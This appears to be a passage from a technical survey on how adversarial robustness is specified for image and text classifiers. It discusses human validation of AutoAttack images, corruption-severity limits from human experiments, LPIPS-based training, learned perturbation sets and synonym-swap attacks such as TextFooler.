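Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the model still trails people by 17 points. Its score is 81% of the human score before the correction and 82% after. Invalid images are part of the reason not to expect a score of 100%, but they don't explain the gap between the model and people. Most of the images the model got wrong were still recognizable, and the average person correctly labeled about 83% of the valid images among them.

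The paper also says that roughly 10% of the altered images no longer fit their labels. That figure comes from the average rater's estimated error rate, 9.54%. By the team's own rule for validity, the share is 727 in 10,000, or 7.3%.

### How far to trust the count of 727

There were only three raters, all from the team. They knew CIFAR-10 well and could see after each batch how often they had matched the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add answers.

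Their rule probably accepts too many images as valid. If two people confidently see a dog and the third confidently sees a horse, the image still counts as a valid image of a horse. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label for an altered digit only when 70% of viewers agreed on it. A comparable threshold for keeping the old label would have rejected more of these photographs.

The count of 727 may be too high, because some of those images may have been hard to recognize before the attack. The model's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of the 10,000 before any attack. In the worked example that Croce and colleagues publish, AutoAttack skips images that a model already misclassifies, so some of the 632 may have reached the raters unchanged. The raters also mislabeled some unaltered images. Their average accuracy was 64% on the altered images and, according to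 the paper, 25% higher on the originals. If that means percentage points, they mislabeled about 11% of the originals, and about 30% of the errors behind the 90.46% figure would have occurred without any attack.

Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model got right. People occasionally mislabel ordinary photographs, so assuming they would label all of these correctly slightly overstates their accuracy. It may overstate the model's accuracy by more. AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the model's answer, so it can't find an image within the budget that people see as a dog but the model still classifies as a horse. Finding such images would take a search like the one that Tramèr and colleagues ran on digits. The 79.49% could therefore include some over-invariance.

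The altered images also depend on the model under attack. AutoAttack was used to find changes that would mislead this network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their human figures don't show how well people would do on images altered to mislead them. This dependence on the model weakens the apparent agreement between the estimated human score of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling near 90%, because a model close to the ceiling would face different altered images, and people might do worse on those. It also means that the 9,273 remaining images can't serve as a fixed test set for other models.

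*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers a little evidence from another model, Fort's own defense, which combines predictions from many layers of a network. Fort attacked it and showed a lecture audience two images from successful attacks, both within 8/255 of the originals. Most people agreed with the model that a house was now a road and a sea was now a mountain. Two images and a short list of possible answers can't show how common this is. Fort also had an interest in the result, because it suggests that some of his defense's failures shouldn't count.

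### Whether human perception is a fixed standard

If people's answers define the reference label, they need to be reasonably stable. Several experiments have tested whether changes designed to mislead networks also influence people. The results depend heavily on how long people see the image, what they have to decide, and which network was used to design the changes.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once, with changes of up to 32 steps in the main test. They added a layer to each network to blur the picture roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before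 adding it, which kept its size but removed nearly all its effect on networks.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or the controls. In the cat-and-dog test, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on altered pictures than on originals, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on controls. In another test, with changes of up to 40 steps, each picture showed neither of the two options, such as an airplane when the choice was between cat and dog. People chose the class the change was aimed at more often than they would have by chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

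Elsayed and colleagues asked whether their changes to the pictures had fooled people or had altered what the pictures showed. They concluded that the changes had fooled people, because they generally made no difference to someone with unlimited time. Their reference label was thus the answer people give after a long look. They added that anyone who fooled people who had unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labels.

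Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with the same numbers of participants. They found error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. When another 50 people judged the cats and dogs with no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% for altered pictures, compared with 8.9% for the control. The researchers say that changes this large may simply hide details that people need.

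They then tried changes of 2 to 16 steps, which includes the 8 steps used in the CIFAR-10 ranking. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelet looked more like a cat. In one of these experiments, people chose the version that the change favored on 52% of trials at 2 steps, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in making the changes chose it on 85.3%. The human effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. Yet when people had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

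These results come from ordinarily trained networks, which *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* compares with adversarially trained ones. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, while equally large changes designed with an adversarially trained network led to the wrong answers described in the previous section. When the researchers picked the wrong answer in advance, people named that animal 60% of the time at an L2 budget of 30, compared with about 11% by chance. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

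On photographs of that size, an L2 change of 30 spread evenly moves every color value by about 20 steps, so the figures don't show how often people would change their answers at 8. They do suggest why Bartoldson's group found so many invalid images. As a model becomes more robust, the changes that still mislead it must alter features that people also use to recognize an object. On this account, invalid images become a problem only for very robust networks, because ordinary ones are fooled by images that still look right.

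### Robust models and people still disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models see much as people do, and so whether their answers could replace human labels. They took four robust models trained on ImageNet and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the models confidently name different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes with no time limit.

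Each of the four models matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on pictures made so that it and another model would give opposite answers. The average of 50% follows from this design, because exactly one of two opposite answers agrees with a given person's, but the results also show that no model did noticeably better than the others. The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

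A stronger test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models matched people on 67.3% of choices on average, while people matched each other on 81.3%. So people answered fairly consistently even on strange, artificial pictures, and robust models were a poor substitute for asking them.

### Which viewing conditions should count

The CIFAR-10 task is to name the object in a picture, so the most suitable reference label is the one people give when they look at a single picture for as long as they need. A brief glance causes mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and would be a sensible standard only if the model had to predict what someone takes in at a glance. Side-by-side comparisons are too sensitive because they detect an influence at 2 steps, where people would still name the same object. Bartoldson's raters named one picture at a time with no time limit,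 so their procedure was sound in this respect, although there were few of them.

The answer options also affect how people label images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the answer options, the choice of images and other design details. With few options, people could make educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Bartoldson's raters had ten options and could mark low confidence, but they couldn't answer "none of these". A "nothing recognizable" option would separate ambiguous images from lucky guesses.

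A change can be easy to detect and still leave the image's label correct, as when a visibly altered picture of a horse still shows a horse. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors identify AutoAttack's images at 8/255 almost perfectly. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a change of 8/255 as its example of a highly altered picture.

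Screening a ranking with untimed human labels would take a lot of work, because AutoAttack makes new images for each model and people would have to check every model's failures separately. For the model with 44.04% robust accuracy, they would have to check about 5,600 images, of which probably few would be invalid. Individual studies run smaller checks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labeled photographs covered with geometric patterns and averaged more than 93% correct at every difficulty level, which supports treating those changes as valid. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a general framework for having people evaluate adversarial images that have no norm limit. RobustBench had not adopted the proposed correction by April 2026, and its score of 73.71% for the top model still counted all 10,000 images.

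## Weather, blur and noise: limits set by experiments with people and by learned distances

Frost on a camera lens changes pixels by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, yet people can often still recognize a car in the picture. A budget large enough to include frost would also allow changes that turn the picture into one of something else. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the pixel norm, either by measuring how much damage to an image people tolerate or by training a neural network to represent the acceptable changes.

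### ImageNet-C and its severity levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, a widely used robustness test, by applying 15 types of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severity levels each. The damage includes noise, blur, weather such as snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. The benchmark measures average error over these 75 versions, which suits weather because weather doesn't adapt to the model. An attack such as AutoAttack instead searches for the worst change.

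Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the severity levels themselves. They motivated the benchmark by noting that snow, blur and pixelation often don't confuse people, but they also observed that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To make the types of damage comparable, they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

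Here E is the error rate for damage type c at severity s. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate doesn't remove the pictures in which nobody could recognize the object. Suppose fog hides the object in 20 of every 100 pictures and both models get those 20 wrong. If AlexNet also misses 60 of the other 80 and a newer model misses 40, the newer model's score is 60/80, or 75%. On only the pictures that people can still recognize, its score would be 40/60, or 67%. The hidden objects therefore make the newer model's improvement look smaller.

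*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers all five levels.

### Measuring how much frost people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used experiments with people to set the limits. They wanted requirements that engineers could check automatically before putting a vision system into a car or another dangerous setting. Their principle is that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions about a picture shouldn't affect the system's decisions either.

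Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision, to choose the types of change. Each entry lists a part of the vision process, such as the light source or the camera, a property of that part, and a way the property can go wrong. For example, defocus blur matches entry 1018, in which the camera's focus changes. They dropped entries that a single altered picture can't represent, such as those about timing or the vision algorithm, and kept 954.

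Hu and colleagues then went through 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and the image-editing library Albumentations. The checklist ruled out only five. They dropped another 14 that couldn't produce a continuous range of strengths. Several of the remaining 31 matched the same checklist entry, so they kept one for each entry covered. This left eight: shifts in the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, color jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

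The checklist establishes that frost can occur and cause harm, but not how much frost still leaves a car recognizable. The settings of the software that adds the frost are a poor scale for this, because the same setting affects different pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make an object easier to see, while brightening a pale one can wash it out. Hu and colleagues therefore defined a visual-change score that compares the altered picture x′ with the original x:

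$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \text{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \text{VIF}(x,x')>1,\\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives a change. It equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and exceeds 1 when the change improves it. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite when people can't see the change. The score is therefore zero for changes that are invisible or improve the image, and otherwise rises towards 1 as information is lost. For one photograph of a car, a change in brightness scored 0.507 and a strong defocus blur scored 0.985. People could still recognize the car in both versions, but ResNet50, a standard image classifier, failed on the blurred one.

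For each transformation, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures. About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Five people labeled each picture, which gave 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with four of the transformations on CIFAR-10.

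To find the limits for frost, the researchers sorted the frosted pictures into equal intervals of visual change and smoothed the results. They set the accuracy limit, t_c, at the lowest interval in which people were significantly less accurate than on the originals. They found the consistency limit, t_p, in the same way, using how often people's answers for the altered picture matched those for the original.

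| Change | ImageNet, accuracy limit | ImageNet, consistency limit | CIFAR-10, accuracy limit | CIFAR-10, consistency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
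| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

Some of these limits are hard to interpret. For contrast on ImageNet, people's accuracy did not drop until 0.77, but their answers became less consistent from 0.28. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the baseline for consistency comes from only about 50 of the 1,000 pairs, the 5% with the least visual change.

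### The two requirements

Each limit gives a requirement for the vision system. *Correctness-preservation* requires the system to be at least as accurate on pictures altered within the accuracy limit as on the originals. For frost on ImageNet, that limit is a visual change of 0.84.

*Prediction-preservation* concerns the system's own answers and needs no reference labels. For frost, it covers changes up to 0.91. The share of answers that stay the same over this whole range must be at least the share that stay the same when the frost is barely noticeable. In symbols, the two requirements are

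$$m_{t_c} \geq m_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{t_p} \geq s_0,$$

where m is accuracy, s is the share of unchanged answers, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline.

Both requirements compare averages, so a model can meet them without giving the right answer, or even the same answer, on every frosted picture within the limit. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three photographs and six brightness changes. ResNet50 was right about one of the three originals and two of the six altered pictures. Its accuracy was one third on both sets, so it met correctness-preservation. It failed prediction-preservation because one of its six answers changed.

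As with robust error, a model that always gives the same answer would pass. Engineers would also need to set a minimum accuracy and test with enough pictures of cars that always answering "not car" would lower the score.

### What the requirements found in 13 models

Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but most of the ImageNet models fell just short. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, dropped from 99.53% on the original pictures to 99.08% on pictures with Gaussian noise.

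The confidence rule also made the test almost impossible to pass. It adds 1.645 standard deviations to the measured drop and requires the total to be zero or less. For ResNet50, the standard deviation was 0.61 points, so its accuracy on noisy pictures would have had to be one point higher than on originals, but accuracy was already within half a point of 100%. The test used batches of 50 pictures, and larger batches would have reduced the standard deviation.

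The results on CIFAR-10 show more clearly that ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C, can misstate how well a model handles the changes people tolerate. The model RLAT classified 98.75% of CIFAR-10-C's frosted pictures correctly as car or not car. Its accuracy was 94.14% on frosted pictures spread more evenly over the range that people tolerate, and 99.48% on the originals. On pictures with altered contrast, it scored 95.50% on the benchmark and 91.33% within the range people tolerate. The benchmark scores were higher because too many of CIFAR-10-C's changes are mild.

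The levels researchers chose exceed the human limits for some corruptions and fall short of them for others. ImageNet-C exceeds the limits for brightness but falls short for frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise. CIFAR-10-C exceeds them for brightness and frost but falls short for contrast and JPEG compression. A benchmark that exceeds the limits may penalize a model for failing where people fail too, while one that falls short misses errors on pictures that people still recognize.

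Hu and colleagues also report that prediction-preservation exposed models that were accurate but inconsistent. Their two examples are weak. One is an ImageNet model that ranked first for accuracy under Gaussian noise and second to last for consistency, but the six models' consistency results lie within 0.13 percentage points of each other, less than the standard deviation of 0.45 points for ResNet50 alone.

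The other example is a variant of RLAT that ranked second for accuracy and last for consistency on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 pictures. The published figures for this test contradict each other. RLAT itself lost 4.84 points of accuracy, so at least 4.84% of its answers must have changed, but the results list only 2.27%. Swapping the consistency figures of RLAT and its variant would remove most of the contradiction. The swap would also match the paper's statement that RLAT came last on JPEG compression, but the variant would then no longer be an example of an accurate but inconsistent model.

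### Why an average limit can be wrong for one picture

A limit of 0.84 means that people's average accuracy holds up to that point, though some pictures may become unrecognizable sooner. The score covers the whole image, so a small patch of frost might hide a distant car while leaving most of the visual information intact. A car that fills the frame could still be obvious at 0.9.

The statistical test can miss a few pictures in which the car is hidden. Suppose an interval contains 250 answers and people label 95% of the originals correctly. The standard error is then about 1.4 percentage points, and a drop is significant only if it exceeds about 2.3 points. If frost makes 4% of the pictures unrecognizable and people guess between two options, their accuracy falls by only about 1.8 points. The test would usually find no significant drop, and the limit would include those pictures. Collecting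 fewer answers would tend to raise the limit further, because a smaller experiment can detect only larger drops.

The limits also depend on the task. A change of color rarely makes a car unrecognizable, but it could turn a green traffic light red. Hu and colleagues say that new data are needed for each combination of task, type of change and source of pictures. For example, the accuracy limit for frost is 0.84 for ImageNet pictures and 0.61 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

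They found that random samples of 60% of their ImageNet pictures gave much the same results as the full set, which suggests the limits carry over to new pictures from the same source. That comparison is rather easy to pass, since each sample is part of the full set.

Because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, the limits may also be too strict for a system that has more time to examine a scene.

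In a follow-up, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, stopped using a single cutoff. They tested 14 types of change on 7,718 people, who again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds but now chose among 16 classes. For each level of visual change v, they estimated the accuracy of people, h(v), and of a model, m(v). The model's score is

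$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\,h(v)-m(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}.$$

The numerator adds up the amounts by which people outperform the model, and the model can't offset them by outperforming people at other levels. A score of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level. If people are only 30% accurate at some level of frost, a model that is also 30% accurate there isn't penalized.

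None of the 19 models, which included the leader of the ImageNet-C ranking at the time, matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. People, unlike the models, coped about equally well with different kinds of noise, so one human experiment might serve for several kinds.

Shen and colleagues still average over pictures at each level. Their score also covers only changes to pixel values, because VIF doesn't suit geometric changes such as rotation.

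### LPIPS and perceptual adversarial training

The human limits apply to one type of change at a time, so a picture with both frost and blur would need another experiment. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted a single distance that would cover many types at once, but only for changes that people can't see. This excludes frost that people can see but tolerate.

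They used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two pictures by how a neural network responds to them. The network processes each picture in layers, and every layer produces a grid of numbers with several channels at each position. LPIPS scales the channel values at each position to a total length of 1, adjusts for the size of the layer, and joins the results from all layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

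$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

This is an ordinary L2 distance between the network's responses instead of between pixels. The original LPIPS also weights the responses to match human judgments of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights.

An experiment tested how well LPIPS, a learned distance between images, matches human judgment. Participants saw an original and an altered picture for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two were the same. The alterations came from seven attacks at three strengths each. LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. Even LPIPS based on an untrained network agreed with people better than the pixel L2 distance did.

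The correlation is between averages for groups of pictures, so it has the same weakness as the frost limit. LPIPS can rank attacks correctly by how visible they are on average and still be wrong about a particular picture.

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel ball in ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS ball. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting models on changes not used in training, including small spatial distortions and recoloring. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models. Under "All four", a picture counts as correct only if the model withstands each of the four attacks listed before it in the table.

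| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recoloring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, using AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

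The LPIPS-trained model did better against all four attacks together than a model trained on those attacks, and it took about a quarter as long to train. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, the best version withstood five attacks together on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training.

The LPIPS-trained CIFAR-10 model's broader protection came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures and less protection against L-infinity changes. Its accuracy was only 9.8% against the strongest attack within its own LPIPS limit, and the best accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 2.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this attack's changes as imperceptible, and if they are, the models are still badly over-sensitive.

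### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so tiny changes to an image can cause errors in it, as they can in a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) demonstrated this in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* with 12,227 sets of three pictures, a reference and two distorted copies. They used only sets for which all five human judges had agreed on which copy was closer to the reference. They then altered the closer copy, in steps too small for people to notice, until the metric scored the other copy as closer. Every metric they tested was vulnerable, including LPIPS.

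These attacks increase a picture's distance from the reference without visibly changing the picture. If the distance exceeds the training limit, the picture falls outside the perturbation set, even though the set should contain pictures like it. The model may then fail on the picture without violating its specification.

The opposite error would be to put visibly different pictures close together, as LPIPS would if it ignored the extra strokes that turn a 1 into a 4. Ghildyal and Liu didn't test for this. It seems a particular risk when the classifier being trained also supplies the distance, as in one version of perceptual adversarial training. If that classifier learns to ignore a feature people rely on, changes to the feature may add less to the distance, and the set may then allow larger changes to it when it should allow smaller ones. Comparing all layers reduces the risk, because early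 layers can still respond to a difference that later ones ignore.

Newer metrics have similar problems. *LipSim* (2023) reports an attack on DreamSim that changes only the reference picture. An L2 change of 0.5 halved DreamSim's agreement with people, and a change of 2 reduced it to zero. The LipSim metric is a replacement with provable robustness. *R-LPIPS* (2023) instead uses adversarial training to adjust how LPIPS weights the network's layers, leaving the network unchanged. This made LPIPS more robust to L-infinity and L2 attacks but did not guarantee robustness.

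The R-LPIPS repair still depends on a pixel norm, because someone has to choose the small pixel changes that shouldn't affect the distance. This is less demanding than defining the whole specification with a pixel norm, since the pixel changes can be tiny while the LPIPS ball still includes larger distortions. The repaired distance is still imperfect, and by Tramèr and colleagues' lemma, making a perfect one would be as hard as solving the classification task.

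### Learning the set from examples

A distance can only say how far apart two pictures are. For rain or a change of lighting, it may be easier to collect examples of the change and train a model to produce more of them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start with pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original x and a changed version x̃. They train a generator g that takes x and a list of numbers z and produces an altered picture. The perturbation set is

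$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert\leq\varepsilon\}.$$

A ball still sets the limit, but it bounds z, the numbers that control the change, rather than the pixels. One value of z might add fog and another blur, and values in between might mix the two. Standard methods for adversarial training and certification can then search over z.

Wong and Kolter propose two checks on a learned set. The *necessary subset* property requires that for each real pair, the set contains a picture close to x̃. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires that real changes have a high probability when z is drawn at random. They prove that their type of generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, has both properties if it is trained well enough.

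Neither check tests whether every picture in the set keeps its label. A set containing every possible picture would fully satisfy the necessary subset property but be useless as a specification. The likelihood check makes a generator less likely to produce mostly irrelevant pictures, but a few invalid ones could remain, and adversarial training could select them because it searches for the worst member of the set.

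The choice of training examples can also introduce invalid pictures. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 types of blur, weather and digital damage at the highest severity level. Hu and colleagues found that CIFAR-10-C's frost exceeds what people tolerate, and *SwordBench* drops the top level of ImageNet-C for a similar reason. If the object in some damaged training pictures is no longer recognizable, a generator that reproduces those pictures accurately will include them in the set. Wong and Kolter set their test radii at 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 using the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training examples' spread, not human judgments.

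The learned set was still useful for training. At a radius of 3.9, adversarial training with it gave 66.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 37.2% for a model trained directly on the damaged pictures. On three types of damage absent from training, the figures were 89.9% and 85.0%.

Wong and Kolter used a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained models to label the materials in them. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the worst generated lighting from 27.1% to 35.4% at the largest radius. On the real photographs, it reached 41.7%, slightly below the 45.2% from training on those photographs directly. Lighting suits this method well because paired photographs of the same scene should have the same labels.

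### G-invariance and the hospital example

Matching pairs of pictures, such as the same scene with and without snow, are often unavailable. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) learn the change from two unmatched collections instead, such as one of snowy pictures and one of pictures without snow. An image-translation network learns to make pictures from one collection resemble those in the other. Training then uses these snowy versions in place of small pixel changes. On parts of ImageNet-C, the method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. They also chained learned changes together to handle two at once, which the separate human limits for frost and blur can't do.

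In a later paper, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, turned this idea into a formal requirement. Suppose G(x, e) is the picture x as it would look in setting e. A classifier f is *G-invariant* if

$$f(x)=f(G(x,e)) \quad \text{for every setting } e$$

and almost every x. Their example is a classifier that looks for cancer in pictures of cells. Hospitals stain and light their samples differently, so e stands for the hospital, and the classifier should give the same answer wherever the picture was taken.

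Their theory assumes that the label doesn't depend on the setting:

$$P(Y=y\mid X=x)=P(Y^e=y\mid X^e=G(x,e)).$$

This is a probabilistic version of the assumption that all changes in the set are valid. Under it, the best G-invariant classifier for the underlying data is provably also the best G-invariant classifier for the worst setting. The assumption is plausible for staining, since changing the dye doesn't change whether the patient has cancer.

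The assumption is harder to check when a network has to learn G from pictures. The translation network splits each picture into content, which it should keep, and style, which it may replace. G-invariance does not check whether the split is right. If the network treated a faint sign of a tumor as style, it could remove the sign but leave the label "cancer", and training would teach the classifier to ignore the tumor. Robey and colleagues show sample pictures in which the cell patterns look unchanged, but a pathologist would need to confirm the labels.

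The learned G can also be too narrow because it comes from only a few hospitals, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be expected to capture all the variation at new ones. In practice, they relax exact invariance and allow a small average difference between the classifier's outputs on original and translated pictures. The method still improved on earlier ones by up to 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. Later work, including *MADOD* (2024), has reused the invariance requirement. *MADOD* applies it to detecting unfamiliar inputs and also learns G with an image-translation network.

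## Synonym swaps that were supposed to keep the meaning

Researchers can't limit text edits to ones too small to see, as they can with pixels, so they have mostly held that a text classifier should ignore edits that preserve meaning. If someone replaces a few words of a film review with synonyms, the review should still express the same opinion, and a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative should give the same answer. To apply this rule, researchers had to determine which words are synonyms in a given sentence, and they usually left that to software.

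### How TextFooler chooses its words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler, an attack that several later studies of synonym swaps examined. It first deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's score for the correct label. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up each word's 50 nearest neighbors in an embedding space, where each word is a point and related words lie close together. The makers of this space had adjusted it so that synonyms were closer together and antonyms farther apart.

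TextFooler discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the sentence too much, according to a second program that turns whole sentences into points and compares them. If a remaining candidate changes the model's answer, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise TextFooler makes the swap that most lowers the model's confidence and goes on to the next word. In outline, the perturbation set is

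$$S(x)=\{x' : \text{sim}(w_i,w_i')\geq\delta \text{ for each swapped word, and } \text{Sim}(x,x')\geq\varepsilon\}.$$

Here sim compares an original word with its replacement, and Sim compares the two texts. The thresholds δ and ε take the place of the pixel budget.

One of TextFooler's targets was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5% after TextFooler replaced about a sixth of the words.

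Jin and colleagues then had two judges assess 100 altered film reviews. The judges' labels for the altered and original reviews agreed 92% of the time. The judges also rated each altered review as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. The figures were lower, 85% and 0.86, for a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A swap that wouldn't matter in a review, such as "girl" for "kid", can change the correct answer in that test. If a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but the kid may not be a girl.

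### Asking whether the meaning survived

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) took 100 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten people rated how far they agreed that the changes in each example preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An attack needed an average of 4 to pass. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an earlier method that searches for swaps with a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

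In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". BERT's classification then changed from positive to negative. This counted as an error, although a person might well have changed their answer too.

For short film reviews alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 in the earlier study. Morris and colleagues explain that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, which draws attention to the changed words, and they also highlighted the differences. The wording of the question may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different judges and attacked different classifiers.

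People can give wrong answers even when asked directly whether a word swap preserves meaning. In a trial run for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), many people agreed that swapping antonyms such as "good" and "bad" generally preserves a sentence's meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context.

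### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues tested how much TextFooler's success depended on bad swaps by raising its thresholds to levels at which people, on average, agreed that the swaps kept the meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 (they list the original value as 0.5, although the TextFooler paper gives 0.7) and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and they added a grammar checker. The table shows how often the attack changed BERT's answer before and after these changes.

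| Dataset | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold made the most difference. Without it, the success rate was between 53% and 87% on the five datasets they tried.

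Some of the remaining successes are real cases of over-sensitivity. One review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive. The low success rates may understate such errors, because the stricter set leaves out valid changes. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some swaps that fall below these thresholds. A threshold based on average ratings can also let through individual changes that people would reject, as with the limit for frost on photographs.

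Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in how TextFooler checks sentences. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a text can drift a long way in steps that each pass the check. When they compared every version with the original, using the same thresholds, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

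They then showed people 100 individual swaps from each of four attacks, with a little of the surrounding text, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree". The other three attacks did worse, at 3% to 13%.

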